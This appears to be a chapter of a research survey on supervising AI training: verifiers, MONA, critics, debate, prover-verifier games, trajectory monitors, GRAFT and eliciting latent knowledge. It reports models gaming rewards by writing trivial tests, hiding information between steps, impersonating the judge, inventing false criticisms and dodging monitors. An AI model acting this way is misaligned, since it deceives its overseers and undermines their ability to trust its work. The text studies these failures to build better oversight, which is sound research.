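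A valid Lean proof does not show that the written argument it was based on is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot found the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. It would have received a reward based on Lean even though the written proof was wrong.

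They found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. At one point the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, but the corresponding Lean result needs five. They accept that Lean establishes the main theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, is impatient with critics who use such small deviations to reject AI proofs, and notes that Lean certifies these proofs far beyond what journals normally require. Both positions are reasonable. The deviation doesn't matter if the task is to find out whether a theorem is true, but it does if the task is to write a proof that people can learn from, because the proof Lean checked is different from the one they will read.

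AI models can help to make these comparisons. When Claude disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how long certain problems take to solve, AI models rather than a mechanical check compared the Lean proof with the printed one. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's paper on this point and reports that OpenAI's Lean proof on the same subject covers a weaker theorem than the one OpenAI announced. Copies of one model are likely to misread a definition in the same way, so they have the same weakness as reward models with correlated errors.

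### Verified software

Programmers can use Lean to prove that software meets a specification, a formal description of what it should do. The proof covers every possible input, whereas tests cover only a few. For example, a program that stores the medians of three test lists and returns zero for every other list would pass those three tests, but programmers could not prove that it always computes the median.

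But suppose the specification for a median function requires only that no more than half of the items are larger than the result. The largest item also meets this condition, so a program that always returns the maximum has a valid proof of correctness. Adding that no more than half of the items may be smaller rules out that program. For a list with an even number of items, however, any number between the middle two still qualifies, so the specification is incomplete if the user wanted their average. Even this small function takes some thought to specify, and John Wentworth's point that specifying a program can take as much work as writing it applies to larger ones.

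Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes verifying a cryptographic protocol. The whole project took people about one to two times as long as writing the paper, compared with the usual ten times. Most of the human effort went into the statements and definitions, which needed dozens of rounds of review. Succinct notes that a full protocol can require someone to audit a thousand lines of Lean.

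Running verified software requires trusting more than the proof. With Lean, the user must also trust the compiler and the runtime, which is the supporting code a program needs while it runs. Testing of one verified program found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, which no specification had ruled out, and the other was a memory error in Lean's runtime.

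### Rewarding steps instead of answers

Most mathematical reasoning that language models write is ordinary prose, which no proof kernel can check. Checking only the final answer misses wrong steps that happen to lead to the right number. Researchers therefore asked whether judging each step would be better.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato and colleagues, 2022) compared two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Outcome-based feedback considers only the final answer, while process-based feedback also considers the reasoning. The two led to similar rates of wrong answers, and outcome-based feedback needed fewer human labels. But sound reasoning required process-based feedback or a reward model that approximated it. The best methods reduced wrong final answers from 16.8%, the previous best, to 12.7%, and faulty reasoning among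 solutions with correct answers from 14.0% to 3.4%. The researchers recommend outcome-based feedback when a reliable and complete measure is available, and process-based feedback in most other cases.

*Let's Verify Step by Step*, published in 2023 by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, reported a clearer advantage for rewarding steps. People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions to harder competition problems, and the researchers trained one reward model on those labels and another on final answers. They then used each model to select the best of 1,860 solutions per problem. The selected solution had a correct answer for 78.2% of problems with the model trained on steps, and 72.4% with the model trained on final answers. The study didn't use either reward model to train a policy, so it couldn't show whether a policy trained on step rewards would learn to exploit them.

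Later reasoning models mostly went back to rewarding outcomes. DeepSeekMath found in 2024 that step rewards worked slightly better than outcome rewards in GRPO, but DeepSeek-AI listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts in developing R1. It had trouble defining what counts as a step and judging whether each step was correct, and using a learned model to judge steps led to reward hacking. Returning to outcome rewards fits the 2022 recommendation if the developer wants only the answer.

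### A grader for proofs and a check on the grader

Checking the final answer doesn't help when the task is to prove something, because the problem already states the conclusion. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a language model, the verifier, to read a written proof, list its flaws and grade it 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier first learns from proofs that human experts graded.

If the verifier is rewarded only for matching the experts' grades, it can earn full reward for giving a proof the 0 it deserves, even if the errors it reports don't exist. A second check, called meta-verification, therefore examines whether the reported errors exist and justify the grade, and the verifier loses reward if they don't.

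The verifier then supplies the reward for a model that writes proofs. This model also has to grade its own proof, and it earns reward for being honest about mistakes:

reward = 0.76 × the verifier's grade + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assessment

The second term is largest when the model's own grade matches the verifier's and the meta-verification finds its reasons sound. A correct proof that the model correctly calls correct earns 1. For a proof with a fatal flaw, the reward depends on whether the verifier finds it (the figures assume that the model's stated reasons get full marks):

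| What the model submits | The verifier finds the flaw | The verifier misses the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed proof, with the flaw admitted | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Flawed proof, declared correct | 0 | 1 |

Under this formula, a flawed proof with an honest confession always earns less than a correct proof. This avoids the problem in the plagiarism example, where a large reward for disclosure made open copying the best choice. But confessing a flaw earns more than hiding it only if the verifier catches more than half of such flaws. If the verifier usually misses a particular kind of error, the formula rewards the model for hiding that error.

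As the model's proofs improve, the verifier needs harder examples. DeepSeek-AI generated these by grading each new proof many times and using meta-verification to confirm any reported faults. In the last rounds of training, this process replaced human graders entirely. Using a lot of computing power to write, check and revise proofs, the final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students, where the best human score was 90.

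These results show that a model can learn a great deal from rewards for written proofs. They are weaker evidence about research papers, where a flaw may be hard to find in a long argument and no expert grade exists. The grader and the meta-verification are also language models, so they can miss the same kinds of errors, and repeated grading won't reveal them. By late 2026, companies were combining both approaches for research mathematics, using Lean to check the inferences and AI models to compare the Lean code with the prose.

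### MONA and plans that take several steps

Grading each step doesn't stop a policy from preparing a trick in one step and benefiting from it in another. With DeepSeekMath's step rewards, a token gets credit for the rewards of its own step and all later ones. An early action that makes a later check easier to fool therefore gets credit when the policy fools that check.

*MONA* (Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes that credit. Training pushes each action to increase only

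immediate reward + the overseer's approval

The approval is a forecast by an overseer, either a person or an AI model, of how much an action will improve future prospects, made when the action occurs. The policy can still learn plans that take many steps, but only if the overseer sees the value of each step in advance.

Suppose a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and earns 1 if the program passes the tests. Thorough tests lead to a pass 50% of the time and a single trivial test leads to one 95% of the time:

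| First action | Credit in ordinary reinforcement learning | Overseer's approval in MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write thorough tests | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| Write one trivial test | 0.95 | 0.2 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial tests because they lead to more reward later. MONA favours the thorough ones because an overseer who reads both sets can tell which is more useful. The percentages and approval scores are invented, but one of the paper's three experiments used this set-up with a language model. Ordinary training taught the model to write undemanding tests, and MONA prevented this. In a second experiment, about loan applications, ordinary training encouraged a model to pass hidden information from one step to the next.

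The third experiment resembles the robot hand that seemed to hold a ball. An agent in a simple grid world is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box in the hole. The agent earns reward for every box it pushes in, so ordinary training teaches it to block the camera's view with one box and then push in others. Blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, so under MONA the agent would learn to do it only if the overseer approved of that move, and an overseer who wants a single box in the hole has no reason to approve.

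MONA's main attraction is that the overseer never has to recognize the finished trick. As long as later rewards don't affect the credit for earlier actions, training gives the policy no reason to set up a later success that the overseer doesn't foresee. This guarantee doesn't cover tricks completed within a single step. If the overseer can't recognize a copied essay, a policy that submits the whole essay in one action gets the same reward as it would without MONA. The paper presents this as trading multi-step tricks for single-step tricks that are easier to deal with.

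With MONA, the policy can't learn good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. If a chess program's overseer is an average club player, a sacrifice that would win the game 20 moves later looks like a blunder and gets low approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning could discover that sacrifice from the game's result. MONA therefore reduces some of the superhuman performance that makes reinforcement learning attractive, and the loss is greater when the overseer is weaker. Developers could try to improve the overseer by training its forecasts on how past episodes turned out. But if those outcomes are scored by the same faulty reward, the overseer will learn that blocking the camera leads to high reward and start to approve of it.

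## Critics, debate and provers that must convince a weaker checker

Under MONA, a policy can learn only the plans its overseer understands, so a better overseer would allow a better policy. Another AI model could help the overseer. If the helper is as capable as the policy, or a copy of it, it may find flaws the overseer would miss. But the helper is also a trained model, so the overseer has to decide whether to trust it.

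### Critics that point out flaws

The simplest helper is a critic, a model that reads an answer and describes what is wrong with it. Critics work well for flaws that are hard to find but easy to confirm, such as copied text, which is easy to confirm once someone has produced the source. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarize passages and criticize summaries by imitating human-written examples (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). One summary set a story about a king in a medieval kingdom but missed that the kingdom was in the video game Minecraft.

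People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. They were also 50% more likely to find the intended flaws in summaries that other people had written to mislead them. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize, but were also better at criticizing their own work. However, models could often recognize a flawed answer without being able to explain the flaw, which gives a human judge little help. The researchers found no clear sign that this gap closed in larger models.

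OpenAI trained its next critic, CriticGPT, with RLHF. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. The contractors recorded each bug, checked that an existing critic missed it at least once in three tries, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because the contractors knew where the bugs were, they could easily tell whether a critique had found them. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

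CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the group that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, had a median of five years' Python experience, and spent about fifty minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring bugs, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

But CriticGPT reported imaginary bugs and trivial faults much more often than people did. A critic that makes more claims is more likely both to mention the real bug and to invent one. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

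McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem made the answer substantially worse. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison favours the critic somewhat, because the 24% covers only answers it flagged. The researchers didn't train a policy on the improved judgements, but assumed that catching more bugs would produce a better one. They noted that a critic could also introduce consistent biases.

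By 2025, OpenAI was using a successor that can open a whole software project and run its code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that developers ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They want it to report the findings for which this value is highest:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

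Suppose that catching a real bug saves 100 minutes, checking a report takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A report is then worth making only if it is more than 25% likely to be right. In training, by contrast, a false alarm wastes no developer's time, but a missed error earns reward. OpenAI therefore accepts over-sensitive checks in training and uses a separate reviewer for developers.

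The reviewer commented on 36% of the code changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Authors changed the code after 46% of these comments, compared with 53% for comments on human-written changes. OpenAI monitors such figures because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, and it might learn to evade its own checks. OpenAI finds the similar rates encouraging, but they cover only problems that the reviewer reported, so they wouldn't reveal a kind of bug that the model always overlooks.

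### Testing help on judges who know less

Researchers can plant flaws to test whether a critic helps, but they also want to know whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. Sandwiching, an experimental design that Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues formalized in 2022, tests this with a model whose ability lies between that of two groups of people. For example, laypeople might answer medical questions with a chatbot's help but without consulting doctors. Researchers use the doctors' answers only to score the laypeople's. The laypeople's method of supervising the chatbot succeeds to the extent that their answers approach the doctors' in accuracy.

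In Bowman and colleagues' experiments, people working with a model answered exam questions and questions about long texts more accurately than either the people or the model alone. Later studies often replace the laypeople with a weaker AI model and the experts with an answer key, which makes the experiments much faster. Both versions of sandwiching need questions that somebody can already answer. A developer who relies on the results has to assume that the method being tested also works on questions nobody can answer.

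### The debate game

A critic can make a false accusation that no one answers. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game that rewards one model for accusing and another for replying. Two models receive a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks one winner, the model that gave the most true and useful information.

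In their example, two models debate where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge can weigh these points without having thought of either. The proposal depends on the empirical claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

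Complexity theory offers an argument for the game's power. Replace the judge with an efficient program H that takes a question q and returns yes or no. Alone, H can answer questions in P, the class of problems that efficient programs can solve. If Alice can supply evidence x for H to check, H can answer questions in NP. If Bob can then reply with an objection y, the answer is yes when

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = yes

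Most computer scientists believe this covers more problems than NP, and further turns add more. If the number of turns can grow as a polynomial in the length of the question, debate can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

Counting primes shows how this works. There are 168 primes below 1,000. If Alice claims 170, she must also state how many are in each half of the range, and at least one of those counts must be wrong. Bob points to a wrong half, Alice divides it again, and after about ten steps only one number is left. The judge only has to add up Alice's counts and test whether that number is prime. For all the numbers up to 2^300, far too many to list, the debate takes about 300 steps.

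But Alice and Bob must know the correct counts to play this well, and the theorem assumes that they have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake about the final statement. Irving and colleagues offer the theory as an analogy, and they ran only one small experiment. In it, a program that saw six pixels of each handwritten digit identified 59.4% of digits correctly, and 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels.

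### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

When debaters have limited computing power, a dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so difficult that nobody can tell which is false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and notes that it arose naturally in debate experiments that Barnes described in 2020.

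Their example uses a number that is the product of two huge, secret primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, without revealing its factors. Alice nevertheless claims that it is prime. She could divide the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claim that none contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but working out which one would require factoring the number, which is practically impossible. If the rules require Bob to challenge one range, he has a one in ten chance of choosing correctly, and Alice can then divide that range again.

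In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still supplies the subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She gains the size of Bob's error if she is right about the direction and loses the same amount if she is wrong.

In the example, Bob says that exactly one range contains a factor and that all ten are equally likely, so each of Alice's claims has a 90% chance of being true. Suppose Alice picks a range and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the claim is true and she gains 0.1, and one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is zero because she doesn't know where the factor is either.

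The theorem shows that Bob can produce suitable probabilities with limited extra computing. The bound on this computing grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. That factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so in practice each level would need to have few subclaims.

An honest Alice can win only if she can answer all the subclaims and the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims' probabilities have only a small effect on the conclusion. Her argument is unstable if the number is prime and she uses the same ten ranges. If Bob again claims that exactly one of them contains a factor, each of his probabilities is off by only 10 percentage points, but his conclusion is completely wrong.

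Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity by a number ρ. The chance of reaching the wrong conclusion must be at most ρ times the largest error in a subclaim. For the ten ranges, ρ is 10. But if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, overturning this majority requires reversing a quarter of the favourable studies. In that case ρ is only 4, however many studies there are.

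The protocol rejects a true conclusion if Alice can support it only with unstable arguments. It also guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. With a ρ of 4 and a depth of 5, this is 1/4,096, while the payoff from the last round alone can be as high as 1. Such a small advantage might be hard to detect in a real training run. An earlier version of the theorem relied on a mistaken definition of stability, which a July 2026 revision corrected.

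### Does debate help weaker judges?

Early experiments asked judges about stories that only the debaters could read. In 2022, short debates between people did not make judges more accurate. In 2024, a study led by Akbir Khan found that debates between strong language models helped weaker judges, and that more persuasive debaters helped them more. Another study that year, led by Zachary Kenton, included tasks such as mathematics and programming, in which the judge could see everything. On those tasks, debate wasn't consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that debate also helped less in the story experiments when the judge could read the text. Some of the benefit therefore came from supplying missing evidence rather than from better checking.

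In their own experiments, one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a copy of it acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker judge saw the whole problem and decided whether the solution was correct. The baseline was consultancy, in which only the proposer argues. The table gives the change in the judge's score, which averages how well it recognizes correct and incorrect solutions:

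| Debater | Judge | Task | Change with debate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0, or +7.3 with simpler instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, not significant |

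Where debate helped, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. This happened when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs without a benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge checked less once a critic took part. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds made no measurable difference.

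People may respond to debate differently from weaker AI models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked people to choose between two claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy brought no improvement. This supports debate as a way to correct false beliefs, but 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing, so the judges' verdicts would still make a very noisy reward. When several people's answers were combined by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

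Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this fall could be due to chance. Larger groups of AI judges didn't significantly improve accuracy.

### Debate as a training reward

The models in these experiments were not being trained to win debates. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate as the reward for training a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model learns to play both Alice, who writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticizes it. A weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays fixed throughout training, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes favour Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25.

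For comparison, the researchers trained the same model with the judge but without Bob. Alice soon learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Alice's reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

With Bob, accuracy stayed close to its peak for much longer, and Alice didn't learn to impersonate the judge. The highest accuracy was 74.7% with Bob, 72.6% without him, and 77.3% when Alice trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the last two. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so when to stop training.

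In early runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, whether or not Alice was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but stopped Bob from explaining subtle mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will normally teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players. In a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with false criticisms.

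Kenton and colleagues also tried a judge that couldn't reason before answering and had to write fewer than fifty words. With this judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. Letting Alice reply raised accuracy nearly to that of debate with the normal judge. In another test, the researchers rewarded Bob for convincing the normal judge of the true verdict, whichever side it favoured. The same model quickly learned to recognize correct solutions when trained to do only that, but Bob was slow to learn to convince the judge, so a good critic is of limited use if the judge can't tell when to believe it.

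Debate training was slower than ordinary training, partly because only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. The study used only mathematics problems with known answers and scored the answers rather than the reasoning. It is the best evidence so far that debate can protect a training reward, but persuasive mistakes may be harder to refute when a problem has no definite answer.

### Provers that write for a small verifier

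Another approach is to train a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first showed that training on correct answers can make a model's solutions harder to check. As their model became better at school mathematics, it solved each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

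Their remedy uses two models from the GPT-4 family, a large prover and a small verifier. The verifier first learns to distinguish correct from incorrect solutions, using problems with known answers. The prover then earns reward for solutions that convince the verifier, which must be correct when it plays the "helpful" role and incorrect when it plays the "sneaky" role. In the next round, a new verifier trains on solutions from both roles, including the ones that fooled the previous verifier, and the prover trains against the new verifier.

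Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. People also judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately than in the early rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those the model wrote before the game, and they were correct much more often. The sneaky prover's mistakes also became harder for people to spot, although this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

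The clearer solutions were less accurate, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the original experiment's accuracy at about 60%, against 80% for a model trained only to get the right answer. They avoid the loss by training a solver only for correctness and a separate translator to rewrite its solutions for the verifier without changing the final answer. In their tests, accuracy was 57.0% before translation and 56.9% after. Their own version of the original game reached only 22.3%, perhaps partly because its prover could not reason before writing.

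Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. A translation only has to match the solver's answer, so it can give sound reasoning for an answer the solver reached by luck. A chatbot did something similar when it replaced a faulty written proof with a valid one in Lean. This doesn't matter if a developer wants only a correct answer with a valid justification, but it makes the translation poor evidence of how the solver works. Both versions of the game also need known answers during training, so they help with harder problems only if the clear style carries over to them.

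The size of the verifier also mattered. Kirchner and colleagues got good results with a verifier trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable with a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, later verifiers didn't become harder to fool, and people found the solutions hard to check. The researchers suspect a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though poorly chosen training settings could also explain the result.

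### When helper and judge share blind spots

Similar models have one advantage as critics, because a copy of the policy probably knows most of what the policy knows, and debate rewards it for revealing the policy's mistakes. This partly addresses the worry in the informed oversight problem that the policy might know something its checker doesn't. But a copy can't report a mistake that neither it nor the policy recognizes.

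Suppose a critic and a judge each miss 10% of flaws. They both miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, and about 3.3% if their mistakes have a correlation of 0.25. If their mistakes coincide completely, they both miss 10%, and the critic catches no flaws that the judge misses.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures such overlaps by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. If they chose at random among three wrong answers, they would agree a third of the time. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer or architecture, and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase, after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Question difficulty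 explained little of this trend. Using a judge from another company may therefore help less as models improve.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among people. By the formula that Afrin and Shihab applied to reward models, averaging three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 reduces the variance of their error by only about 15%, compared with 53% at a correlation of 0.2. Some of the models' correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. The study therefore provides stronger evidence against averaging several models' forecasts than it does about how often an AI critic would miss a bug.

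*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) studies a situation closer to that of an AI judge. Two models assessed the same claims, and both accepted 13.3% of the false ones. The figure fell to 9.1% when the researchers used probes, which read a model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its written answer. The probes were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated, at 0.28 compared with 0.25 for the written answers. Some of the shared mistakes were contradictions, which a developer can find without knowing the truth. In the others, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so comparing their answers would not reveal the mistake.

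## Checking how the output was produced

An agent's trajectory, the full record of what the agent did on a task, can reveal that it copied a bug fix even when the finished code looks just like original work. The record includes the commands the agent ran and the files it opened and edited.

### A monitor that reads the agent's commands

*The Verification Horizon* describes a monitor that reads trajectories during reinforcement learning and reduces the reward for suspicious ones. It looks for a list of patterns, such as searching for the original pull request or opening a web page that shows the merged fix. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer reads a sample of new trajectories, prioritizing those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. If the reviewer finds a recurring shortcut, the Qwen Team adds it to the list.

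The team compared a model trained with the monitor to an unmonitored one on three SWE-bench benchmarks. The last row of the table is the sum of the two rows above it:

| Average share of attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for a shortcut | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Passed the tests and flagged | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests and not flagged | 40.22% | 60.53% |
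| Passed the tests, in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The unmonitored model passed more often, so anyone who looked only at test results would have preferred it. But late in its training, its unflagged passes fell sharply, even though its overall pass rate could remain high.

The monitor that set the penalties also decided which passes counted as flagged. If the monitored model had switched to shortcuts that weren't on the list, those passes would count as clean and the table wouldn't show the change. The monitor may also have flagged some of the unmonitored model's passes because of innocent searches, which would make that model's 40.22% clean-pass rate too low. Among unflagged attempts, the pass rate was about 65% without the monitor and 61% with it, so clean passes rose because more attempts were unflagged, not because those attempts succeeded more often. That is still a real gain if the flags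 are accurate, especially since agents may turn to shortcuts mainly on hard tasks.

An independent test would need a check that played no part in training. For example, people could read a random sample of unflagged passes from both models without knowing which model produced them. If they found no shortcuts in 300 unflagged passes by the monitored model, the true share of such passes that used shortcuts would very probably be below 1%, assuming the readers could recognize a shortcut. The AI reviewer doesn't meet this standard, because its findings are fed back into the monitor. Both models could also be given new tasks in an environment that doesn't contain the fix. A pass would then be good evidence of skill without anyone having to classify the agent's behaviour.

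### Learning from flagged outputs in parameters that are later removed

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalizing what a monitor flags can teach a model to avoid being flagged. Their alternative, gradient routing adapter fine-tuning (GRAFT), leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor to decide which parts of the model learn from each output.

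In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) freeze the original model and add two groups of new neurons to each of its layers. They delete one group after training and keep the other. Both groups are active while the model attempts the training tasks. The update from each attempt changes both groups unless the monitor flags the attempt, in which case it changes only the removable group, at twice the usual strength. An attempt earns no extra reward for escaping the monitor.

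GRAFT also slightly adjusts GRPO's advantages. Suppose a group contains one honest success, two failures and one flagged success. GRAFT excludes the flagged output from the mean, which is then 1/3, but includes it in the standard deviation, which is 0.5. The honest success gets an advantage of +1.33 and each failure gets −0.67. These three advantages add up to zero, so the flagged output doesn't bias the updates to the permanent neurons. The flagged success also gets +1.33, but it updates only the removable neurons.

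The model must also learn to work without the removable neurons, so part of the time it is trained with them switched off, usually on a separate set of tasks where it cannot cheat.

The main experiment used an 8-billion-parameter model and a number puzzle, in which the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model submitted both its solution and the code for testing it, so it could cheat in several ways. The monitor recognized only one of the three main ways. The results were:

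| Training method | Attempts that cheated |
|---|---|
| Penalty for flagged attempts | About 26% |
| Two groups of neurons, but no use of the monitor | About 22% |
| GRAFT, before removal | Up to 38% |
| GRAFT, after removal | Almost none |

After the removal, the model solved puzzles at a rate about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model in a version of the task where cheating was impossible. The best alternative did about as well. The second row shows that deleting half of the new neurons isn't enough by itself.

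This experiment doesn't show that GRAFT can remove cheating that the monitor misses, because the kinds it missed never spread during training. The kind it recognized already earned full reward, so the model had little to gain from the others. Better evidence comes from six toy tasks with a much smaller model (135 million parameters). In some of these tasks, the model was still cheating in ways the monitor missed when training ended, and deleting the removable neurons reduced cheating more than any other method did. Audits of outputs require every kind of error to have some chance of being inspected, but here the monitor had no chance of flagging some kinds of cheating.

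Ward and colleagues aren't sure why this works. Training the removable neurons on flagged cheating may make unflagged cheating more probable too. The model then has less to learn from an unflagged example, so the permanent neurons change less. The removable neurons may also absorb most of an update because they already contain features related to cheating. The researchers have limited evidence for either explanation. Both require flagged and unflagged cheating to have something in common, and GRAFT can fail if they don't.

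The method often produced a model that did the intended task less well than one trained with penalties, possibly because some useful skills ended up in the deleted neurons. If cheating takes over completely during training, the model has no honest successes left to learn from. On the toy tasks, the model needed practice with the removable neurons switched off, and without it performance fell to nearly zero on two of the six. That practice used the same tasks and penalized flagged outputs, so the monitor did have some influence on the reward there.

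A third experiment used a 32-billion-parameter model but no reinforcement learning. The model learned to imitate recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the attempts involved cheating, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. The trained model never cheated on 99 test tasks, even when instructed to, whereas a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%. Without such instructions, models trained with most of the methods cheated on fewer than 5% of tasks, so the advantage was much less clear. The researchers also used only one training seed per method.

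The reinforcement learning results come from small models, tasks completed in a single response, and monitors that follow simple rules. The researchers chose settings where penalties were known to fail. They haven't tried GRAFT with an AI judge as the monitor, which developers would probably use for open-ended work.

### A report of the truth and a report of what people would believe

Reading a model's commands won't reveal a memorized fix, because the model doesn't have to open a file or visit a website to find it. Leading models had memorized fixes for some tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The information missing from the commands may be in the model itself, which is why Arbital suggested letting the checker see the model's thought process.

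In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center named the problem of extracting such information "eliciting latent knowledge". Their example is an AI that protects a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions, and people choose the actions whose predicted video looks good. But a thief could take the diamond and place a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the AI may have to represent the theft in its internal activity. The developers therefore train a reporter, an extra component that reads this activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault.

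The difficulty is that two very different reporters can give the same answers during training:

| What happens | What the video suggests | A reporter of the truth | A reporter of what people would believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | It is there | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and puts up a picture | It is there | "No" | "Yes" |

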